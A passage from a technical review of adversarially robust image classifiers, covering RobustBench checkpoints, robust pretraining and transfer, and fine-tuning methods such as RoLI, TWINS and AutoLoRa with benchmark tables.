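| Swin-L | ARES 2.0 | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-L | MIMIR | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, generated images | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, generated images | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
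| WideResNet-70-16 | Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, generated images | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |

RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, so small differences in their scores mean little. The two Swin transformers' scores differ by six images. An ordinary ResNet-50 in the same collection has 76.52% clean accuracy, less than several of the robust networks. Those networks are larger and newer designs, so the comparison doesn't show that robustness no longer lowers clean accuracy.

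### How the ConvNeXt and transformer checkpoints were made

Vision transformers and ConvNeXt normally start by cutting the image into separate squares and turning each square into features in one operation. Singh and colleagues replaced this step with a convolutional stem, a short series of small, overlapping filters. They then trained the models against a two-step APGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

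For the smallest ConvNeXt with this stem, they added the other parts of their training method one at a time. The robust accuracies below are for budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 75 in ℓ1, although the network was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, 50 epochs | 64.2% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| Starting from an ordinary ImageNet network | 69.1% | 42.2% | 42.4% | 19.7% |
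| Also with heavy data augmentation | 69.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 24.6% |
| Also with 300 epochs | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

Heavy data augmentation (distorting, blending and partly erasing the training images) contributed the most, but it depended on starting from standard pretrained weights, since training a ConvNeXt this way from random weights failed. So these robust checkpoints are fine-tuned versions of standard ones. Singh and colleagues also tried starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of the dataset, and found no further benefit.

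The stem matters most for attacks the network was not trained against. Without it, the same ConvNeXt scores less than one point lower under ℓ∞ attacks, but ten points lower under both ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

### What to check before reusing a checkpoint

The accuracy in a table applies only to one way of feeding images to the network and one kind of attack. A new user should check at least the following:

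- Norm: the best network for one norm may not be the best for another. Among the larger networks from Singh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B is 1.5 points ahead of ViT-B under ℓ∞ attacks, but ViT-B is ahead by 7 points in ℓ2 and nearly 9 in ℓ1. For an attacker whose norm is uncertain, ViT-B is the better choice.
- Budget: robustness drops quickly beyond the budget used in training. ConvNeXt-B trained with 4/255, and at 8/255 its robust accuracy falls from 56.1% to 30.4%.
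- Resolution: images should be about the size the network trained on, though somewhat larger ones can help. At 256 by 256 pixels, ConvNeXt-B gained about one point in both clean and robust accuracy without any retraining. At 320 by 320 pixels and a budget of 8/255, it lost 2.5 points of robust accuracy, because the attacker has more pixels to change.
- Input scaling: Croce and colleagues evaluate networks on pixel values from 0 to 1, and a network that needs other values converts them itself. A user who converts the images first will do it twice.
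- Licence: the model zoo uses the permissive MIT licence by default, but the people who submit a model can choose another. ImageNet itself has separate terms.

Applying the attack budget after pixel values are normalised can also make a network look far more robust than it is. The CIFAR-10 network from Rice and colleagues subtracts an average colour from each pixel and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.25. If a tester applies a budget of 8/255 to the normalised values, the attacker can change the original pixels by only about 2/255.

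Some high-ranking entries are also awkward to fine-tune. The fourth-ranked ImageNet entry is a MixedNUTS mixture of two networks, and the third contains the MeanSparse operation, which did not hold up against attacks adapted to it on CIFAR. A plain network further down the list is a better starting point.

### Adversarial pretraining on small ImageNet pictures

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) tested whether robustness learned on one dataset helps on another. Researchers had reason to doubt this because adversarially trained networks generalised badly even to test images from their own dataset.

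They shrank all the ImageNet images to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, and adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 to recognise the 1,000 classes. They then fine-tuned all of its weights adversarially on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for only five epochs, at a learning rate of 0.001. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, with 10 attack steps in training and 20 in testing.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
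|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Only pretraining against untargeted attacks gave substantial robustness. Ordinary pretraining did not, nor did pretraining against targeted attacks, which push the network towards a particular wrong class.

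ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, so the benefit might come from seeing more pictures of dogs and trucks. To check this, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and repeated the experiment with a smaller network. Its robust accuracy was only 1.04 points lower than with all the classes. This was a quick check with one pair of networks, but the small drop suggests that most of the benefit comes from general features of photographs.

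In another experiment, they froze the backbone and adversarially trained only the head. Robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than for the networks trained from scratch. The backbone had never trained on a CIFAR image, so most of this robustness must have come from its pretrained features. Fine-tuning the whole network raised robust accuracy by a further 10.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on CIFAR-100.

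### How much of the gain was real

The comparison with training from scratch was too favourable to pretraining. The 45.8% baseline is the 2017 figure from Mądry and colleagues, and Rice and colleagues later used early stopping alone to reach 56.8% under a ten-step attack. Five epochs of fine-tuning leave little time for robust overfitting, so stopping early probably accounts for much of the original 11.6-point gain.

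AutoAttack gives a fairer comparison. RobustBench lists the pretrained CIFAR-10 network at 54.92% robust and 87.11% clean accuracy, compared with 53.42% and 85.34% for the larger, early-stopped network from Rice and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the pretrained network has 28.42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about five points less than under PGD. A slightly deeper network trained with adversarial weight perturbation on CIFAR-100 alone reaches 28.86%.

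Pretraining therefore improved accuracy less than it first seemed to, but it saved a great deal of training time on the new task. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes at least ten times as long as ordinary training, but someone who downloads the pretrained weights needs only the five epochs of fine-tuning.

In a more recent test with larger networks, Singh and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt-B to a budget of 8/255 with 25 more epochs on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it adversarially on three other datasets. It reached 93.55% clean and 58.17% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 74.83% and 34.24% on CIFAR-100. The best comparison in the model zoo, a WideResNet-70-16 trained on each CIFAR dataset alone, reached 85.29% and 57.14% on CIFAR-10, and 60.86% and 30.03% on CIFAR-100.

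The ImageNet weights brought a large gain in clean accuracy, 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100, and a smaller gain in robustness. The architectures also differ, so the weights may not account for all of the improvement. The best networks trained on generated CIFAR images are far more robust than either network.

Flowers-102, a collection of flower photographs in 102 classes, is closer to a typical user's data. ConvNeXt-B reached 83.98% clean and 54.77% robust accuracy on it. The smaller ConvNeXt-T reached 50.89% robust accuracy, three points more than a similarly sized transformer that was also less robust on ImageNet. On the CIFAR datasets, these two smaller networks were almost equally robust. Robustness on ImageNet is therefore a reasonable guide to robustness on new images of similar size and kind, but a weak guide for tiny images.

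### Robust pretraining without labels

Hendrycks and colleagues needed labels for more than a million images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, instead used self-supervised learning, which generates both the tasks and their answers from unlabelled images. They tried three such tasks. In Rotation, the network identifies how far an image has been turned. In Jigsaw, it identifies how the pieces of an image have been rearranged. In Selfie, it chooses the right patch to fill a gap.

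Adversarial training works the same way on these tasks as on ordinary classification. For Rotation, the attacker alters a rotated image so that the network misjudges the angle, and the network trains on the altered image. After pretraining, a new head replaces the old one and training continues on the labelled task.

The main experiments used the CIFAR-10 training set for both pretraining and fine-tuning, so pretraining added no new images. Even so, Selfie pretraining followed by adversarial fine-tuning raised robust accuracy by 3.83 points and clean accuracy by 1.3 points over adversarial training from scratch. The network also reached its best robust accuracy after 50 epochs of fine-tuning instead of 99.

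Chen and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial versions of both pretraining and fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning contributed most of the robustness, and robust pretraining mainly made the fine-tuning faster. Ordinary fine-tuning of robust weights kept some robustness, but less than adversarial fine-tuning did. Hendrycks and colleagues got a strong result by training only the head, but their backbone had learned from a much larger labelled dataset than CIFAR-10, the only data Chen's backbone saw.

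Networks trained on different self-supervised tasks had different weaknesses, so Chen and colleagues also combined three fine-tuned networks into an ensemble. It reached 86.04% clean accuracy and 54.64% robust accuracy in their own tests. When the ensemble was later tested with AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 51.56%, lower than that of the single network from Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Reuse without new adversarial training

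Adversarial fine-tuning still requires an attack at every update. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2020) tested whether a user could avoid this by freezing a robust backbone and training only a new head on unaltered images. They found that the resulting classifier inherited robustness from the backbone.

A frozen backbone cannot adapt to the new images, which limits clean accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole network on unaltered images made it more accurate on the new task, and an added penalty for moving the features away from those of the original robust network preserved much of the robustness. The penalty comes from lifelong learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. This approach suits users with little data or computing power, but it can only preserve robustness that the original network already has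 on the new images.

Salman and colleagues fine-tuned robust and ordinary ImageNet networks on unaltered images from a range of smaller datasets and compared their clean accuracy. The robust networks often did better, even though they had been less accurate on ImageNet. This may be because adversarial training removes fragile patterns that help only on the original dataset and leaves features that are more widely useful. The comparison covered only clean accuracy, so it is not evidence that the fine-tuned classifiers would withstand attacks.

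### From robust features to a robust classifier

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, explain mathematically why a new head can inherit robustness. A backbone turns the image x into a list of features g(x), and the head has a list of weights W_j for each class j. The score of class j is the weighted sum W_j · g(x). Suppose the network predicts class y. Under an attack δ, its lead over class j becomes

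original lead + (W_y − W_j) · (g(x + δ) − g(x))

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term can reduce the lead by at most the length of W_y − W_j times the length of g(x + δ) − g(x). The prediction therefore cannot change as long as, for every other class j,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ < original lead / ‖W_y − W_j‖

For example, if the lead is 3 and the two weight vectors are a distance of 2 apart, an attack must move the features by at least 1.5 to change the answer. If no allowed attack moves them that far, the classifier is robust on this image, regardless of the task or how the backbone was trained.

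Nern and colleagues also derive a bound on the loss. For each image, they find the largest distance that an attack can move the features, and they call the average of these distances the adversarial sensitivity score. With cross-entropy, the average rise in loss under attack is at most

2 · (length of the longest W_j) · (sensitivity score)

They tested this with two robust networks, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, each with a frozen backbone and a new linear head. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) and Intel Image (landscape and city photographs). The last column follows from their figures for the weights.

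| Backbone | New task | Sensitivity score | Rise in loss under attack | Bound on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.14 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 60 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 9.4 | 213 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.47 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.80 | 19 |

The bound holds in every case but is more than ten times too high, so it cannot predict the actual loss. The sensitivity score is more useful for comparing tasks on the same backbone. For the ImageNet network, it correctly ranks Intel Image as the easiest and Fashion-MNIST as the hardest. Scores are less meaningful for comparing backbones, because making a network's features ten times as large also makes its score ten times as high without making it any less robust.

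The score does not depend on labels or the new head, so a user can calculate it from unlabelled images of the new task before training anything. A much higher score than on the original dataset is a warning. The ImageNet network lost much of its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and Nern and colleagues suspect that those low-resolution images were too different from its training data. A user could not have predicted this from the network's published robust accuracy.

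Nern and colleagues also trained the heads with a penalty on large weights. For the CIFAR-100 backbone on CIFAR-10, the rise in loss was 0.46 with the penalty, compared with 0.74 without it. Part of this may not be a real improvement, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor reduces the rise in loss without changing any predictions.

A backbone can also fail the theory's condition and still support a robust classifier if attacks move the features in directions that do not affect the head's output. In practice, a search only approximates the largest feature movement, so passing the test does not prove robustness. Full fine-tuning changes the backbone, so its original sensitivity score no longer applies.

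### A proof for tasks the model has not seen

The linear-head theory assumes that the backbone's features remain stable on the new task. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) goes further and proves, in a simplified setting, that adversarial pretraining can teach a model to build robust classifiers for tasks it has never seen. The model learns in context, meaning that it receives labelled examples in its input and its weights do not change.

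Each task consists of two bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class, centred on opposite sides of zero. The tasks differ only by a rotation, so the distance between the clouds and their shape stay the same. The model receives unaltered examples from both clouds, then classifies a point that an attacker has moved. The ℓ2 limit on this move is smaller than the distance from zero to either centre.

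For such clouds, the most robust classifier has a known formula. When the features are independent and feature i has mean μᵢ and variance λᵢ, its weight is

μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. Suppose the first feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are 1 and 10, because the second feature is weak but has little noise. They give 92% clean accuracy, but only about 1% under an attack with a budget of 0.51. For that budget, τ is 1 and the best weights are 0.5 and about 0.1. These rely mainly on the first feature, which is harder to reverse, and give 85% clean and 69% robust accuracy.

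An adversarially pretrained transformer learns to apply the formula with the right τ to whatever examples it receives. As the numbers of pretraining tasks T and examples N grow, its robust error approaches the lowest possible for the task, with a gap of order 1/√T + 1/N. An ordinarily pretrained transformer learns the formula with τ = 0, so more data does not make it optimal against attacks unless all the relevant features have the same variance. In that case, τ shrinks every weight by the same factor and the predictions stay the same.

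The model also needs enough layers. One example is enough to bring clean prediction within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error, but robust prediction needs a number of examples proportional to √d, where d is the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues found that the number of examples needed to train a robust classifier from scratch grows at the same rate, so pretraining does not remove the need for extra data in this setting.

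Real tasks differ by much more than a rotation. The transformers in the proof are also linear, so they lack the softmax function that ordinary transformers use to weigh their inputs. The main theorem assumes that training finds the best possible weights, and the paper shows that gradual training does so only in a two-layer case.

A small experiment tested six-layer transformers with softmax on two-class problems made from real images, whose classes were absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%. This second result is barely useful, because a model that always gives the same answer gets 50% when the two classes are equally common. The proof makes robust transfer without new adversarial training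 plausible, but no one has yet demonstrated it at this level of generality with large public checkpoints.

### Attackers can download the backbone too

If a company builds a classifier on public weights, an attacker can use the same weights. Without knowing the new head or even the task's classes, the attacker can search for a small change to an image that moves the backbone's features as far as possible, which is the movement Nern and colleagues measure, and then try the altered image on the company's system. If the features move far enough in a direction that affects the head's output, the prediction changes. One search may work against several systems built on the same backbone.

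Arakelyan (2024) studies this threat in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* by varying what the attacker knows about how the target model was made. The attacker uses that knowledge to build substitute models and tests whether attacks on them also work on the target. A separate type of attack uses the shared backbone directly.

Fine-tuning all the weights should make such attacks less reliable because it changes the features, but a short run may not change the features much. A robust backbone also limits how far a small change to the input can move its features, which is a reason to prefer one even when the attacker has a copy. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret is a weak defence in either case, so a white-box test is the safer way to measure the finished classifier's robustness.

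## Adversarial fine-tuning of a robust checkpoint

Adversarial fine-tuning runs the usual adversarial training loop on the new task's images, but it starts from robust weights and can leave most of them fixed. The procedure is as follows:

1. Load the robust weights. Build resizing and colour normalisation into the model, so that the attack budget applies to the original pixels.
2. Replace the head with a new one that has one output for each class of the new task. Its weights usually start at random.
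3. Choose which weights may change and freeze the rest.
4. Attack each batch of training images with PGD. The gradient has to travel back through the whole model, including the frozen layers, to reach the pixels.
5. Compute the loss on the altered images and update the weights that may change.
6. After every epoch, attack a held-out set of validation images. Keep a copy of the weights whenever robust accuracy on this set reaches a new high.
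7. At the end, run AutoAttack on the best copy, using test images that played no part in the earlier choices.

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) used typical settings in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*: seven PGD steps of 2/255 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They fine-tuned for 20 epochs on the CIFAR datasets, 40 on Caltech256 (photographs of objects in 257 classes) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), and 60 on CUB200 (200 species of bird). Their validation set for Caltech256 had only three images per class, 771 in total. The choice of epoch is therefore imprecise, because chance can shift robust accuracy measured on so few images by a couple of points.

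Full fine-tuning uses low learning rates because large early updates would damage the backbone's robust features before the head had learned to use them. The head starts with random weights, so the gradients that reach the backbone through it carry little useful information at first. Hua and colleagues searched for the best base rate for each method. For full fine-tuning it was 0.0005 on all five datasets. For a head on a frozen backbone it was between 0.05 and 1, since no pretrained weights could change. These rates apply to AdamW, which scales each weight's update separately, and do not carry over to plain gradient descent.

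### Which weights to train

Hua and colleagues compared six options, starting from robust ImageNet transformers in the ARES 2.0 collection:

- Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model.
- Adapters are small added networks, one in each layer, that compress the features, apply a non-linear function and expand them again.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 weights and a rank of 16, this means 32,768 trainable numbers instead of about a million.
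- Bias-only tuning updates the constants that layers add to their weighted sums.
- Visual prompt tuning adds a few trainable vectors, ten per layer in this study, to the patch features that a transformer processes.
- Linear probing trains the head alone.

All the parameter-efficient methods also train the new head. The table shows averages over CIFAR-10 and Caltech256 for a plain vision transformer (ViT) and a Swin transformer. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-10 at 8/255.

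| Weights trained | ViT clean | ViT robust | Swin clean | Swin robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.17% | 44.15% | 85.19% | 54.13% |
| Adapters | 83.14% | 49.57% | 85.24% | 54.22% |
| LoRA | 82.63% | 50.72% | 83.52% | 53.57% |
| Biases | 82.69% | 50.07% | 84.88% | 54.69% |
| Prompts | 82.09% | 50.52% | 84.99% | 55.23% |
| Head only | 81.89% | 42.02% | 82.98% | 45.89% |

On the Swin transformer, linear probing is clearly worse than the other five methods, which are within two points of one another. On the plain transformer, full fine-tuning is also well behind the methods that train a small share of the weights. These results don't support a fixed ranking, but training a few weights inside the backbone seems to be enough when the checkpoint is already robust.

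Linear probing saves little time compared with full fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned a Swin transformer on Caltech256 with seven-step PGD. Full fine-tuning took 13.5 hours and linear probing took 12.0, because most of the computation goes into generating the attacks, which requires running the whole network with either method.

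### Inherited and newly trained robustness

On Caltech256, linear probing of the Swin transformer gave the highest robust accuracy of the six methods, 54.47%, and full fine-tuning the lowest, 49.13%. The two methods switched places on CIFAR-10, which the averages don't show.

To find out why, Hua and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on unaltered images. Ordinary training adds no robustness, so any robustness left afterwards must come from the checkpoint. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD-10 for the Swin transformer.

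| Weights trained | Caltech256, ordinary | Caltech256, adversarial | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.16% | 49.13% | 0.92% | 59.12% |
| Adapters | 3.90% | 52.73% | 4.26% | 55.70% |
| LoRA | 1.49% | 50.25% | 13.51% | 56.88% |
| Biases | 0.79% | 52.43% | 7.06% | 56.94% |
| Prompts | 11.50% | 53.07% | 14.62% | 57.38% |
| Head only | 47.10% | 54.47% | 21.91% | 37.30% |

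Training only the head on unattacked Caltech256 images gave 47.10% robust accuracy, and adversarial training of the head added only 7.37 points. The frozen backbone still computes the features that made it robust on ImageNet, and Caltech256 is similar enough to ImageNet for those features to work. Every other method changes the features, and ordinary training with those methods destroyed most of the robustness, even when only the biases were trained.

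On CIFAR-10, the frozen features fit the task less well. Linear probing reached 90.33% clean accuracy after ordinary training, compared with 98.66% for full fine-tuning, and the frozen features provided less robustness. This matches Nern and colleagues' results with a frozen ImageNet backbone on low-resolution images.

On Caltech256, full adversarial fine-tuning from a robust checkpoint scored about 14 points higher than the same training from a standard checkpoint, which reached only 34.77%. The robust start therefore helped even though every weight could change. Hua and colleagues subtract the ordinary fine-tuning result from the adversarial one and conclude that 99% of the robustness is new. This calculation is too simple because adversarial fine-tuning starts from the robust weights, not from the fragile network that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

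Their measurements also suggest that comparing the clean accuracies of ordinary linear probing and ordinary full fine-tuning from the same checkpoint can predict, with little compute, whether adversarial linear probing will do well. On Caltech256, the ordinary probe was only 3% worse in relative terms, and adversarial linear probing beat adversarial full fine-tuning by 11%. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary probe was 8% worse, and adversarial linear probing lost by 37%. Across five datasets and 51 trained models, the correlation between the ordinary and adversarial gaps was 0.896. Many of the data points share a model, and there were only five datasets, so the comparison is useful only as a first check.

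Whether linear probing ranks first on Caltech256 depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, it scored 65.7%, slightly behind adapters (66.7%), prompts (66.3%) and biases (65.8%). Zhao and Bagchi also found a different order with the same type of network and dataset, although they trained with a one-step attack. In their PGD-10 tests, adapters reached 56.86%, biases 55.50% and linear probing 52.21%. Full fine-tuning was again last, at 50.13%.

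Inherited robustness also declines beyond the perturbation budget used in the original training, which was 4/255 for these checkpoints. On Stanford Dogs, linear probing scored 73.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255, the best of the six methods with a random initial head. At 8/255 it scored 30.9%, ahead of only full fine-tuning. A user who needs robustness at the larger budget has to train the backbone for it.

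### Training the head first

Hua and colleagues' Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI) combines linear probing, which preserves the robust features but cannot adapt them, with full fine-tuning, which adapts them but does not preserve them. RoLI first trains the new head adversarially with the backbone frozen, then unfreezes the chosen weights and continues adversarial training. Because the head already works when the second stage begins, the backbone receives useful gradients from the first update.

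Adapters and LoRA modules start at zero in the second stage so that adding them does not change the model's output. Hua and colleagues left out prompts because even a prompt of zeros receives some of the transformer's attention, which changes the output.

They applied RoLI to four methods: full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA and biases. Averaged over these and five datasets, clean accuracy rose by 3.88 points and robust accuracy under PGD-10 by 2.44. Full fine-tuning gained the most:

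| Dataset | Random head, clean | Random head, robust | RoLI, clean | RoLI, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02% | 59.12% | 94.18% | 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36% | 35.62% | 76.25% | 37.38% |
| Caltech256 | 77.35% | 49.13% | 83.78% | 55.42% |
| CUB200 | 70.83% | 31.55% | 74.28% | 32.03% |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.85% | 24.79% | 91.55% | 45.57% |

Stanford Dogs accounts for two-thirds of the average gain in robustness in this table. Its images come from ImageNet, so the backbone had already learned to recognise these breeds and had probably trained on many of the same pictures. Linear probing alone scored 91.55% clean and 45.45% robust there, nearly identical to the full procedure, so the second stage added almost nothing. The gain is large mostly because full fine-tuning from a random head had lost so much robustness. Over the other four datasets, the average gain in robustness was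 about 2.6 points.

On CUB200, however, RoLI lowered the robust accuracy of adapters, LoRA and bias tuning by 1.5 to 4.2 points. Linear probing reaches only 24.56% robust accuracy on that dataset, so the head it produces may have been a poor initialization.

The benefit for full fine-tuning also holds under AutoAttack, where average robust accuracy rose from 48.3% to 57.0%. Those averages use a budget of 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the other three. On CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy rose from 54.9% to 56.3%.

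The extra stage is slow because it also needs attacks. A faster variant trains the initial head on unaltered images. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning from such a head reached 52.85% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 49.13% from a random head and 55.42% with RoLI. This is more than half of RoLI's gain for a small part of the extra training time. On CIFAR-10, however, the variant gained only 0.2 points, compared with 1.7 for RoLI.

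### TWINS and the statistics of the old data

Another way to preserve robustness is to keep the batch normalisation statistics stored in the checkpoint. Batch normalisation, which many convolutional networks use, subtracts a mean from each feature and divides the result by a standard deviation. During training, the network computes both from the current batch and stores running averages for use at inference. Ordinary fine-tuning gradually replaces the stored ImageNet averages with those of the new task.

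*TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses two copies of the network that share all their weights except those in the normalisation layers. The Frozen Net normalises with the stored ImageNet statistics, and the Adaptive Net with those of the current batch. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on ImageNet, but a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in the current batch. A value of 5 then becomes 3 in the Frozen Net and 1 in the Adaptive Net, and the shared weights have to work with both.

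For each batch, the trainer attacks the Adaptive Net and sends half of the altered images through each copy. It then multiplies the Frozen Net's loss by an adjustable coefficient, adds the Adaptive Net's loss, and updates the shared weights. Splitting the batch keeps the amount of computation close to that of classic adversarial training. After training, the user discards the Frozen Net.

Liu and colleagues first tried two more direct ways to preserve the checkpoint's robustness. One penalized changes to the checkpoint's features, as Shafahi and colleagues had done when fine-tuning on unaltered images. The other continued training on selected ImageNet images alongside the new ones. With adversarial fine-tuning, neither method improved clean or robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech256, both raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues suspect that these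 constraints are too strong and interfere with learning the new task.

The TWINS experiments used the robust ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues, which was trained with a perturbation bound of 4/255. Fine-tuning lasted 60 epochs with ten-step PGD at 8/255. The robust accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack, also at 8/255.

| Dataset | Classic, clean | TWINS, clean | Classic, robust | TWINS, robust |
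|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77% | 91.24% | 48.46% | 49.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.48% | 70.72% | 23.47% | 26.73% |
| Caltech256 | 75.90% | 76.86% | 43.85% | 43.69% |
| CUB200 | 65.74% | 68.09% | 22.82% | 22.33% |
| Stanford Dogs | 60.09% | 64.98% | 12.30% | 14.37% |

On average, clean accuracy rose by 2.18 points and robust accuracy by 1.21. Clean accuracy improved on all five datasets, while robust accuracy improved on three and fell slightly on two. When both sides of the comparison used the TRADES loss instead, the average gains were 1.46 points in clean accuracy and 0.69 in robust accuracy.

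The ImageNet statistics explain only part of this. Liu and colleagues set the Frozen Net's mean to 0 and standard deviation to 1 for every feature. Accuracy fell on all datasets, so the ImageNet values matter, but on some datasets it was still higher than with classic training.

The rest of the benefit seems to come from the size of the gradients. With ordinary batch normalisation, doubling the weights that produce a feature also doubles its mean and standard deviation, so the output stays the same. The size of the weights then affects only the gradient, which grows as the weights shrink. With fixed statistics, the size of the weights also affects the output. TWINS had larger gradients than classic training without more relative variation between batches, and its weights moved away from the checkpoint faster. It also reduced robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by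 2.86 points between the best and the last epoch with classic training, and by 0.52 with TWINS.

TWINS needs stored statistics, which ConvNeXt and most vision transformers don't have. They use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation afresh for each input. Liu and colleagues suggest that their argument about gradients extends to such networks, but they tested only the ResNet-50.

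### AutoLoRa and the conflict between clean and attacked images

During fine-tuning with the TRADES loss, *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) measured the angle between the gradients of the loss's clean and adversarial terms with respect to the backbone's parameters. The gradients were often nearly perpendicular and sometimes pointed in conflicting directions. An update that reduces one term may therefore leave the other unchanged or increase it.

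AutoLoRa gives the clean images a separate path. During training, the backbone has a LoRA branch of rank 8, which adds about 5% as many weights as the backbone of a ResNet-18. Clean images pass through the backbone plus the branch, and their gradient updates the branch but not the backbone. Attacked images pass through the backbone alone. The loss has three parts:

λ₁ · (clean loss through the branch) + (1 − λ₁) · (loss on attacked images) + λ₂ · (difference between the two predictions)

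The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TRADES also uses, measures the difference between the backbone's predictions and the branch's. Minimizing it trains the backbone to imitate the branch, so the backbone learns indirectly from clean images. After training, the user drops the branch, so classification takes no longer than before.

If the branch has accuracy a on clean training images, the loss weights are λ₁ = 1 − a and λ₂ = 6a. At 20% accuracy, λ₁ is 0.8 and λ₂ is 1.2, so the clean loss has a large weight. At 90%, they are 0.1 and 5.4, and training concentrates on attacked images. The learning rate starts at 0.01 and halves when robust accuracy on validation images stops improving, after which training resumes from the best model weights so far. APGD uses much the same rule for the step size of an attack.

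Xu and colleagues compared AutoLoRa with TWINS and with plain fine-tuning on the TRADES loss. They started from the same ImageNet checkpoints and added DTD, a collection of texture photographs. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for ResNet-50.

| Dataset | TRADES loss | TWINS | AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.67% | 51.73% | 52.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.26% | 28.37% | 29.50% |
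| DTD | 23.35% | 23.88% | 25.59% |
| Stanford Dogs | 12.73% | 14.41% | 17.44% |
| CUB200 | 23.09% | 23.71% | 24.40% |
| Caltech256 | 42.17% | 42.27% | 42.63% |

AutoLoRa is the most robust method on every dataset, beating TWINS by an average of 1.2 points, though its clean accuracy is about a quarter of a point lower. The results for ResNet-18 are similar, with a gain of 1.2 points in robustness and a loss of 0.7 in clean accuracy. The differences are small, but Xu and colleagues ran each experiment three times and found them statistically significant. They chose the best epoch by PGD-10 accuracy on the test images, which somewhat inflates the results in all three columns.

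It is less clear that the separate path causes the improvement, because AutoLoRa also trains directly on the true labels of attacked images, which the TRADES loss does not. The automatic learning rate is probably not the cause, because it left the robust accuracy of TWINS almost unchanged on the CIFAR datasets and lowered it on DTD. The main advantage of the automatic learning rate is that it avoids the search for good settings that Liu and colleagues had to do on each dataset.

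### Comparing the methods

Hua and colleagues report that RoLI averaged 46.25% accuracy under PGD-10 over five datasets, compared with 39.32% for AutoLoRa and 36.41% for TWINS. But they took the AutoLoRa and TWINS figures from the original papers, which used a ResNet-50, while RoLI used a much stronger Swin transformer. Plain full fine-tuning of that transformer averaged 40.04%, more than either AutoLoRa or TWINS, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is best on equal terms.

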